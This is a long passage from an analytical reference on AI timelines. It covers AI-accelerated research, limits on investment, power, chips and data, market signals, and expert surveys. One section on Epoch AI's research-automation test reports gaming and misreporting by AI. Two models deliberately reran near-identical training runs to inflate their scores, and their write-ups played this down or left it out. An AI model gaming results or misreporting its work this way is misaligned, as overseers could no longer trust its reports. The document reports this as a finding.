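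With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. If algorithms account for half the growth in effective compute, overall progress is then only 1.4 times as fast. Kwa's figure is for spring 2026 and METR's estimate is for October, so they do not contradict each other, but an increase from 2.5 to 10 in about five months would be very rapid. Either AI now helps a great deal with work other than coding, or at least one of the estimates is very inaccurate.

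### Google DeepMind's account

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists two thresholds for machine-learning research, automation and acceleration, as not reached. FutureSearch puts the chance that Google reports crossing such a threshold before the end of 2027 at about 31%.

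A few weeks later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems helped researchers design, tune and debug the models, and generated training data. Kavukcuoglu said that people would continue to oversee the process, and did not claim that it runs on its own.

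These statements need not conflict, because AI can do a large part of the work on each model without making the overall pace much faster. Four releases in five weeks show that Google can finish products quickly, but the models differ in their balance of speed and depth, so they are not four successive steps in capability. The October report is better evidence about pace because it refers to an index that the company tracks over time, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the speed-up.

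Moderate uplift is also hard to detect in an index. On Cotra's assumptions, doubling the speed of researchers' work makes overall progress only about 20% faster if algorithms supply half the growth, so Google's researchers could be getting much more done while the index stayed close to its trend. A doubling of overall progress would be much easier to detect, so the gap between Google DeepMind and Anthropic is probably partly real. Google may use AI less effectively in research, or Anthropic may have improved faster for reasons that METR could not fully separate from the effect of AI.

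### Whole projects without human direction

Epoch AI has also tested how far AI can get with an entire research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how it gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip and asked them to invent a new training technique. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable had seen it.

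On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. But Sol's method made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for this and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which was no real improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score, and their reasoning showed that this was deliberate. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. People would have to check such work carefully, which would use up some of the time AI saves.

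Newer models that already knew of the human method did better but still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Carrying out a research idea is evidently still difficult for AI, even when someone else supplies the idea.

Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. They gave agents two research questions from completed but unpublished human studies, and asked the researchers behind those studies to judge the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. The same failures appeared when the team repeated the test with a different model and different software around it. Mint Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that the team recorded its predictions before the runs, which makes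 it harder to reinterpret the results afterwards.

Agents do much better when a computer can score each attempt. In an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program in two days and found about 20 that together made training roughly 11% faster. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did poorly in Epoch AI's test, carried out the later stages of training for a smaller OpenAI model on its own, from a fairly vague prompt. The model seems to be far better at applying known methods than at inventing new ones.

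None of these tests measures uplift. A scientist who supplies the ideas and checks the results can gain a lot from an agent that can do neither. Epoch AI also set a demanding standard by choosing a published success, since human researchers try many ideas that fail. Three projects are too few to establish a trend, although Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. The tests are still evidence that AI cannot yet run the whole research loop, which it would have to do for Eth and Davidson's condition to apply.

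### What researchers and forecasters expect

People who work on AI disagree about what will happen once AI can do AI research itself. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up coding, then handles parts of a project under human direction and eventually runs complete research cycles. Their predictions diverged after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

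Company researchers have seen more of the newest systems, but they also work among people who believe in rapid progress and have a financial stake in it. The interviews cannot separate those influences. The sample may also favour people who take the idea seriously, because only 25 of the 182 invited researchers agreed to take part, and ten of them came through professional contacts or recommendations.

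Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The most common reasons were to avoid helping competitors and to save scarce compute for research. If the participants are right, public benchmarks will lag further behind the best systems, and forecasters will need evidence from inside companies to notice a change in the pace of progress.

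METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* asked experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with very good forecasting records, for the probability of a threefold speed-up in AI progress. The experts gave 20% and the superforecasters gave 8%. Both groups answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which put a threefold speed-up at one company at the edge of the plausible range.

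### Adding acceleration to a timeline

Suppose a milestone is six years away at the pace of progress before October 2025. The table shows how long it takes under different assumptions about acceleration.

| Pace relative to the earlier rate | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 6.0 |
| Stays at 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Stays at 2 | 3.0 |
| Starts at 2 and doubles every year | 1.6 |
| Starts at 2 and falls steadily back to 1 over two years | 5.0 |

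How the acceleration changes over time matters at least as much as its present size. A forecaster who accepts METR's factor of two can still arrive at a timeline anywhere from less than two years to five, depending on whether improvements in AI more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Since the evidence does not show which will happen, forecasters should give some weight to each possibility instead of using one multiplier.

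Forecasters can easily count AI's help twice. METR's latest doubling time for time horizons, about 3.6 months, comes from a period when AI was already contributing to research, so halving it to allow for AI-driven acceleration would count that contribution again. To avoid this, forecasters can either start from the pace before October 2025 and apply the whole acceleration, or start from the recent pace and add only the acceleration still to come.

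Confusing uplift with acceleration causes an even larger error. Dividing the six years by an uplift of ten, instead of an acceleration of two, would put the milestone seven months away.

New data should show fairly soon whether an assumption about this acceleration is wrong. If the acceleration is growing, Anthropic's index should gain more over the next year than it did over the last, and agents should begin to pass tests like Epoch AI's. If the index returns to its earlier pace while employees report growing productivity gains from AI, either their reports are unreliable or compute has become the main constraint. Forecasters could tell which if companies published how their researchers spend their time and how long experiments wait for chips.

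## Testing whether investment can keep growing

Forecasts based on rising compute fail if companies cannot keep raising their spending. A shortage of money, electricity, chips or training data could stop the increases. The table gives a rough date for each shortage.

| Limit | Current figure | When it could bind |
|---|---|---|
| Money | AI investment averages 3.6% of US output a year | 2027 for weaker companies, around 2028 for the industry if spending doubles every year |
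| Electricity | Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 | Already at some sites, around 2028 more widely |
| Chips and memory | Computing power of new AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year | Memory is already short, and upgrading a chip plant takes about two years |
| Training data | Roughly 300 trillion tokens of public human text | Between 2026 and 2032 |

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued in 2025 that growth in investment, energy, hardware and data could all continue until 2030. It named investor sentiment, tight regulation and supply bottlenecks among the most likely causes of a slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, the report was commissioned by Google DeepMind, which has a stake in the answer. The list of risks has held up well, since both investors and voters turned against data centres in the autumn of 2026.

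### Revenue, cash and debt

Fast-growing revenue is the best reason to think that spending can continue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Their combined revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Revenue is also evidence about capability, because customers pay for work they find useful. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used revenue as one of three ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, and all three gave similar dates.

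These totals are run rates, which extend a short recent period to a full year. Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12. That gave $81 billion at the end of October, but reported third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. One strong month raises a run rate quickly, so reported revenue is a safer guide to whether a company can pay its bills. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, puts OpenAI's run rate at about $70 billion, although its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion equals only $40 billion a year.

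Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed since the spring. Its run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 but rose by 25% between the end of July and the end of October, a pace that would multiply it by about 2.4 over a year. In its filing, the company warns of a further slowdown, possibly a sharp one.

Anthropic has to pay about $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 under contracts and leases it has already signed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That total is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace, and nearly all of it is for computing. In November the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The proceeds of about $81 billion would cover that year's computing bill on their own. Anthropic then owes another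 $381 billion by the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year. To cover that as well as staff and other costs, its revenue probably has to at least double.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* that the company expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, on revenue of about $35 billion. This cash burn is roughly 80% higher than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027 even if revenue triples. It is still trying to close a $20 billion funding round, which would cover about six months at that rate. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, so borrowing is expensive. Even so, it raised its planned compute spending from $600 billion in February to $856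 billion in July, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

The large cloud companies have profitable older businesses to draw on, but they too are running short of spare cash. Capital spending will take nearly all of their operating cash flow in 2026, according to an Arete Research analysis cited in Saxena (2026), *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*. Alphabet and Meta already have negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more than their operations bring in, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The $3 trillion in commitments includes leases of up to 30 years, far longer than the useful life of an AI chip.

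A rough calculation shows how much AI revenue would have to grow. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. Suppose the cloud companies hold spending at the $740 billion planned for 2026, and 80% of it buys equipment that lasts five years. They would eventually write off about $590 billion a year, about three times the size of today's market. AI revenue does not have to cover all of that, since some of the equipment serves advertising and ordinary cloud customers. If revenue keeps tripling every year, it will reach $590 billion within about a year. If it grows 30% a year, it will take more than four years.

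Investors became less patient in autumn 2026. In late October the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.58% in one session on worries about the cost of AI infrastructure, as The News International reported in *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* (2026). A larger fall on 5 November, two days after voters rejected data centres (Oreskovic, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, 2026), left the Nasdaq about 12% below its October record (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). The price of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which depends heavily on borrowing, reached a record (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). On 4 December Nvidia lost another 7%, this time because investors doubted that AI sales could pay for the infrastructure (EconoTimes, *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly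 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop*, 2026).

The largest builders still pay for much of their construction from their own cash, so lower share prices do not stop it directly. Lower prices do more harm to companies such as OpenAI and CoreWeave that need outside money. Anthropic completed the largest share sale in history two weeks after the November fall, so investors were still willing to finance a company whose revenue was growing fast. But its market value dropped from $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading to about $1.4 trillion in early December.

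### How many doublings fit in the economy

Spending that grows faster than the economy takes up a rising share of it, and that share cannot rise forever. Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, shows AI investment averaging 3.6% of GDP a year, more than the US spent on railways, motorways or telecoms during their construction booms. The time left before spending reaches a chosen ceiling is:

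years = ln(ceiling ÷ current share) ÷ ln(growth in spending ÷ growth in output)

The table starts from 3.6% and assumes that US output grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

| Growth in AI spending | Years to 5% of output | Years to 10% | Years to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 70% a year | 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 19% a year | 2.6 | 8.2 | 13.7 |

AI investment can double for only one more year while staying below 10% of output, and for only two while staying below 20%. All private investment in the US, including housing, has been roughly 18% of output in recent years, so spending even 10% on AI would mean giving up much other investment or attracting very large sums from abroad. The last row matches the analysts' consensus in Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*, in which capital spending by the largest cloud companies rises from about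 $1 trillion in 2026 to $2 trillion in 2030. On that path, growth would already slow sharply in 2027.

The ceiling is approximate. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so applying the same percentage to the whole world allows two more doublings. AI that raised output would also raise the ceiling, but it would have to do so soon.

Training runs could keep growing for a while after total spending levels off. A developer that raised one run's share of the world's AI computing from 1% to 10% would give that run ten times the compute, even if the world's total stayed the same. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) assumes that a company could gather 10% to 40% of the available supply. Devoting more of the supply to one run would take chips away from paying customers and experiments, so it is a poor way to sustain growth for long.

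### Electricity

The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026. They used about 485 in 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, or 386 terawatt-hours, enough to run 44 one-gigawatt sites at full power all year.

This is probably too little to sustain the present growth in computing. If each gigawatt does about a third more computing every year, as at OpenAI in 2025, and AI facilities used 100 terawatt-hours that year, AI computing could grow about 1.8-fold a year under the agency's projection. If they used only 50 terawatt-hours, it could grow about 2.1-fold a year, still less than the 2.5-fold growth in the computing power of new chips.

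The actual figure could exceed the projection. The projection is based on governments' stated policies and already allows for slow grid connections and equipment shortages, which companies are working to avoid. Anthropic, for instance, plans gas-powered data centres. But lack of power has already left some chips idle. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports that Amazon is allegedly taking in billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment every month, although some sites have no electricity for it.

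Bigger sites also tend to take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives examples ranging from a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, due two years after construction began, to Meta's Hyperion, which exceeds 1.5 gigawatts and takes four to five years. A company that orders each new data centre only after seeing what the previous generation of models earned therefore has to wait longer for each one to be built.

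Local opposition could add to the delay. Reuters reports that UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction put at risk about 30% of the data centre capacity expected to open in the US in 2028. If total capacity would otherwise double that year, losing 30% of the new capacity would put it about three months behind schedule. A single delay of that size would hardly change AI timelines, but the same loss every year would slow growth by almost a quarter.

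Epoch AI's 2024 analysis also found electricity to be the tightest physical limit. It estimated that the largest training run possible in 2030 would be about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations given the available power, 9 × 10<sup>29</sup> given chip production and 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> given the available data. With training compute growing fivefold a year, developers would reach the chip limit about 11 months after the power limit, and the data limit six months after that.

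### Chips and memory

According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, sales of AI computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock of chip-printing machines grows by only 20% a year, so the remaining factor of about 2.1 has to come from better designs, better use of the machines and AI's growing share of advanced chip production. That share cannot rise indefinitely, because AI chips will eventually have displaced most of the phone and computer chips that the same plants make.

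A major upgrade to a chip plant takes about two years, so money approved at the end of 2026 can begin to ease a shortage in late 2028. The International Energy Agency lists memory and chip packaging among the components in short supply. Manufacturers can raise money to expand, as the memory chip maker SK Hynix did by selling $26.5 billion of shares in July, but this does not shorten the delay.

Rental prices help distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of customers, because they rise when chips are scarce. Todd reported in spring 2026 that computing prices had risen 30% in four months, after falling about 30% a year for several years. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

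By late November there were signs of a reversal. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* suggests that some start-ups had rented too many servers. Unsold servers can coexist with an electricity shortage, since a server is useless without a powered building. But if rents keep falling for servers that are already running, companies have bought more computing than customers want and will probably cut their spending.

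### Training data

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that humans have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and projected that developers would be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032. Under a common rule for efficient training, the amount of data grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, a developer needs about 2.2 times as much data each year, so one that now uses a tenth of the available text would run out in just under three years.

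Limited data is easier to work around than the other constraints, because developers can reuse text, add images and video, or generate new data with existing models. Reinforcement learning depends more on tasks with checkable answers than on additional text. Bengio and colleagues still list data, along with energy, among the bottlenecks that could slow or halt progress before 2030. A data shortage would first appear as smaller gains from each larger training run, and spending might keep rising for a year or two before investors noticed.

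### Three paths for investment

If spending keeps growing at its recent rate, developers can continue to enlarge training runs, run more experiments and serve more users. AI revenue probably has to keep roughly tripling every year to pay for this. At that rate, You and Bye calculate, AI companies would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but the calculation implies that within six years either growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the economy.

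If spending growth slows around 2028, companies will still be able to buy more computing power each year because chips will keep improving. With spending growing 19% a year and chip performance per dollar improving 49% a year, purchases of computing power would grow about 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. The growth of training runs, which has been fivefold a year, would have to slow much more. Researchers would continue to improve algorithms, though with fewer experiments than they had expected. Demanding milestones could arrive years later, as Whitfill and colleagues estimated. This path is the closest to analysts' expectations, and it doesn't require anything to go unusually well or badly.

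If investment collapses, existing chips and knowledge remain. If purchases of computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then halved, the world's stock of AI computing power would still grow by about 45% that year, because each dollar would buy more than it did a year earlier and nearly all the old chips would still work. Surviving companies could also buy equipment cheaply from failed ones. This advantage would fade within about five years as the chips wore out or became obsolete, whereas the fibre-optic cables left over from the telecoms crash of 2000 remained useful for decades.

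Businesses would also continue to adopt the models that already exist. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for some time even if model progress stops. The largest training runs would be harmed most, along with developers that depend on outside money. Google, which has advertising revenue, could keep training frontier models for longer than OpenAI.

The choice of path matters more for later milestones. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. A slowdown starting in 2028 would come too late to affect Kokotajlo's median but could delay Lifland's considerably.

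### What interest rates and share prices imply

Some economists look for timelines in financial markets, where investors have money at stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect a catastrophe. When people save less, borrowers have to offer them more. A simple version of the standard model is:

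real interest rate = impatience + (a × growth in consumption) + yearly risk of catastrophe

Here *a* measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1% a year, *a* equal to 1, growth of 2% and no risk of catastrophe, the rate is 3%. If investors were certain that growth would jump to 20% a year in ten years, a 30-year bond would have to pay about 15% a year. Actual rates have stayed far below that, and Chow and colleagues concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

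This is good evidence that investors as a whole are not confident of an early date, but it cannot rule out that they see a substantial chance of one. A bond's price reflects its average value across possible futures, and a fixed payment is worth very little in a future where everyone is rich. In the example above, a 10% chance of the jump in growth raises the 30-year rate only from 3% to 3.3%, and a 50% chance raises it to 5.2%. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily hide the rise to 3.3%.

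The theory has other weaknesses. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would lower interest rates. An investor who correctly predicts a change 20 years away may have to wait most of that time to profit, and no investor could profit after a catastrophe. Companies that borrow to build data centres can push rates up without anyone expecting transformative AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term US bond yields fell on average after major model releases in 2023 and 2024. In the standard model, this means investors came to expect slower growth or to think extreme outcomes less likely. Investors may have been wrong, since people inside AI companies know more about the newest systems.

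Dates for transformative AI are even harder to infer from high share prices. Anthropic is valued at $1.4 trillion, about 21 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If investors expect it eventually to trade at five times revenue, it would need about $280 billion in annual revenue to justify today's price, and more to compensate them for the wait. A very successful software company could reach $280 billion without AI transforming the economy.

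Share prices also depend on which companies receive the profits. On 14 September Nvidia fell more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, as Roytburg (2026) describes in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*. Investors were separating companies that need AI spending to continue from those that could profit by cutting it. The November fall likewise followed votes about data centres rather than disappointing models. Forecasters can use such movements to judge whether investment will continue, but a fall in AI shares is not evidence that the technology has stopped improving.

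## Reading surveys and forecasting panels since 2022

Surveys and forecasting panels ask people directly for dates and probabilities, whereas market prices give only indirect evidence of what investors expect from AI. Most of these forecasts have moved earlier since 2022, in some cases by more than a decade within about a year. But organisers differ in what they ask, whom they ask and how they combine the answers, which can change a headline date by decades without any change in opinion.

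### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it emailed every author it could reach who had published at one of six leading venues the year before, and offered each $50. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 people answered, or 15% of the 18,459 whose email addresses worked. The 2022 survey covered only two conferences and had 738 respondents.

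To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gives most questions to a random subset of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and 774 estimated when labour would be fully automated. The average forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues found that this date came forward to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 50% date for full automation of labour came forward from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023.

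Researchers revised their nearer and more concrete forecasts much less. The year by which they gave HLMI a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the year by which they gave AI a 50% chance of success moved one year earlier on average, though it moved later for 11 of them. Their general outlook seems to have changed more than their expectations of what AI would do next.

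AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that more than 1,000 researchers took part. Their median date was about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The 2023 respondents had put a similar milestone in 2050. On this question at least, another year of progress had not made the forecast earlier. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, the same month AI Impacts published the survey.

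### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join. Users enter a probability distribution for a date and can change it whenever they like. The site combines these into a community forecast that gives recent entries more weight, so its median responds to news within days.

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one concerns "weak" AGI, a single system that can do several things a typical college graduate could do. It must, for example, explain how it works, solve the maths section of the SAT from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median forecast was 2050 in early 2020, October 2042 in early 2022 and January 2026 about a year later. By February 2026 the median had moved later, to about 2027,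 according to the newsletter *AGI Timelines* (2026).

The harder question requires a system to pass a difficult Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari. It must also average 90% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of the coding problems in the APPS set at the first attempt. The median forecast moved from 2060 in 2020 to 2031 in February 2026. A post written after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and preserved by Longterm Wiki, already put it at mid-2030, with quartiles at December 2026 and March 2039, so the whole shift had happened by then.

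A median like this tends to move later simply because time passes. If the event has not happened by the median date, half of the original probability remains, so a forecaster who has learned nothing else should move the median to the date at which the original curve reached 75%. When January 2026 passed without weak AGI, that question's median moved by only about a year. Either forecasters had expected any delay to be short, or newer models had made them more confident.

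Metaculus's criteria are easy to verify, but they may not measure the abilities that matter most. AI companies have little commercial reason to build one system that can both write code and assemble a model car. If nobody builds one, the harder question could remain unresolved long after AI can do most office work.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and panel

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity's survival. Superforecasters and subject experts first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, compared with 6% for experts, and the groups disagreed most about AI. In both groups, the participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. These figures are weak evidence about timelines,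 because a forecaster can expect AGI within ten years and still think extinction very unlikely.

The institute started LEAP, its standing panel, in the summer of 2025. It surveys the panel about once a month and usually reports the median answer. AI Impacts recruits new respondents for each survey, but the institute can ask LEAP panellists the same question again, so a change in the result is less likely to come from a change in who answered.

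The AGI forecast mentioned earlier comes from LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a date of 2050 (quartiles 2039 and 2065). The median superforecaster also gave 80%, and a date of 2047.

In the same wave, the institute repeated a question from the first one about how much AI will matter by 2040. Panellists spread their probability over the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who had completed both waves:

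| Average expected level in 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| General public (a separate sample) | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, nearly closing the gap between the two groups. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

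On average, experts now give a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, for a combined 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. That threshold is close to this reference's definition of transformative AI. Yet their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. One likely reason for the difference is that AI could transform the economy without meeting the panel's definition of AGI, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Another is that the 35% is an average, which a minority with very high probabilities can pull up, whereas the AGI figure is based on medians.

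The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon help explain its late date for AGI. At the start of the survey, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. That implies a doubling about every seven months until the end of 2026, then only about every three years. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028 and the public by 2037. Some panellists may have doubted that METR could measure an 80% horizon of eight hours, because it probably means a 50% horizon of more than 30 hours, and METR's task suite at the time was unreliable above 16. If the experts did expect progress to slow that much, a reader who expects the recent trend to continue has a specific reason to disagree with their date of 2050.

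### Who answers

The choice of group can move a median by many years. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person:

| Group | Response rate | Respondents | Median 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on AGI | 65% | 72 | 2040 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI | 49% | 43 | 2048 |
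| Most-cited AI researchers | 29% | 29 | 2050 |
| Greek AI association | 10% | 26 | 2050 |

The median for all respondents was 2040, the same as for the AGI enthusiasts, who replied at the highest rate and made up 42% of the sample. The medians for the other three groups were eight to ten years later.

A more recent example is the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which 59 attendees of a summit on existential security answered in February 2026. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033, 17 years before the LEAP experts' median. The blogger titotal pointed out in a comment that people who worry about AI's present harms but don't think AGI is imminent are unlikely to attend such a summit. Some attendees may have come because they had studied the evidence closely, so their forecasts could still be more accurate than the LEAP panel's. But their agreement with one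 another is weak evidence that AGI will come soon, since believing that it may is one of the main reasons to attend.

AI Impacts reduces this problem by inviting everyone on a fixed list and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", but a response rate of 15% still leaves room for bias. Katja Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's method reports that researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. In 2023 this group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other researchers, so the survey's date is probably slightly late. Even if half of the invited researchers had studied in Asia, correcting for the difference would move the date by only about a year. AI Impacts also found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average.

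Bias from opinions is harder to measure than bias from demographics, because nobody knows what the people who declined would have answered. Grace compares the survey's 15% response rate with the 4% rate of a similar survey by another team. By that comparison, 15% is respectable for a survey of this kind, but this doesn't show that the other 85% hold the same views.

### How the format changes the answer

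AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for years and the other half for probabilities, and the second group's answers imply later dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows how large the effect is in the raw answers. When AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI could do the job of a retail salesperson by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked for the year in which the probability would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents gave a year before 2043.

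The median answers for HLMI were all round numbers. Among respondents who gave years, the medians were 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Among those who gave probabilities, the medians were 10%, 30% and 50% for HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. People who round this heavily are probably giving a rough impression, so a difference of two or three years between surveys means little.

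Rounding also affects comparisons over time. If researchers answer "20 years" in every survey, the predicted date moves a year later each year although nobody has changed their mind. Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead whenever they are made. The estimated time until a famous maths problem is solved fits this pattern, as it changed only slightly, from 27 years in 2023 to just over 29 in December 2024.

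### How analysts combine the answers

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey and found that the choice of method changes the headline date by decades:

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour only, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

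(The 2110 for full automation differs slightly from the published 2116.)

Adamczewski made two changes to produce the last row. He combined the questions about tasks and occupations, because they concern nearly the same event and press reports mention the earlier date far more often. He also used the median respondent for each year instead of the average. Suppose five researchers put the probability of reaching a milestone by some early year at 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 95%. The average is 32% but the median is 5%. For a later year they might answer 10%, 80%, 95%, 100% and 100%. The average is then 77% and the median is 95%. The median curve therefore starts lower, ends higher and suggests less uncertainty.

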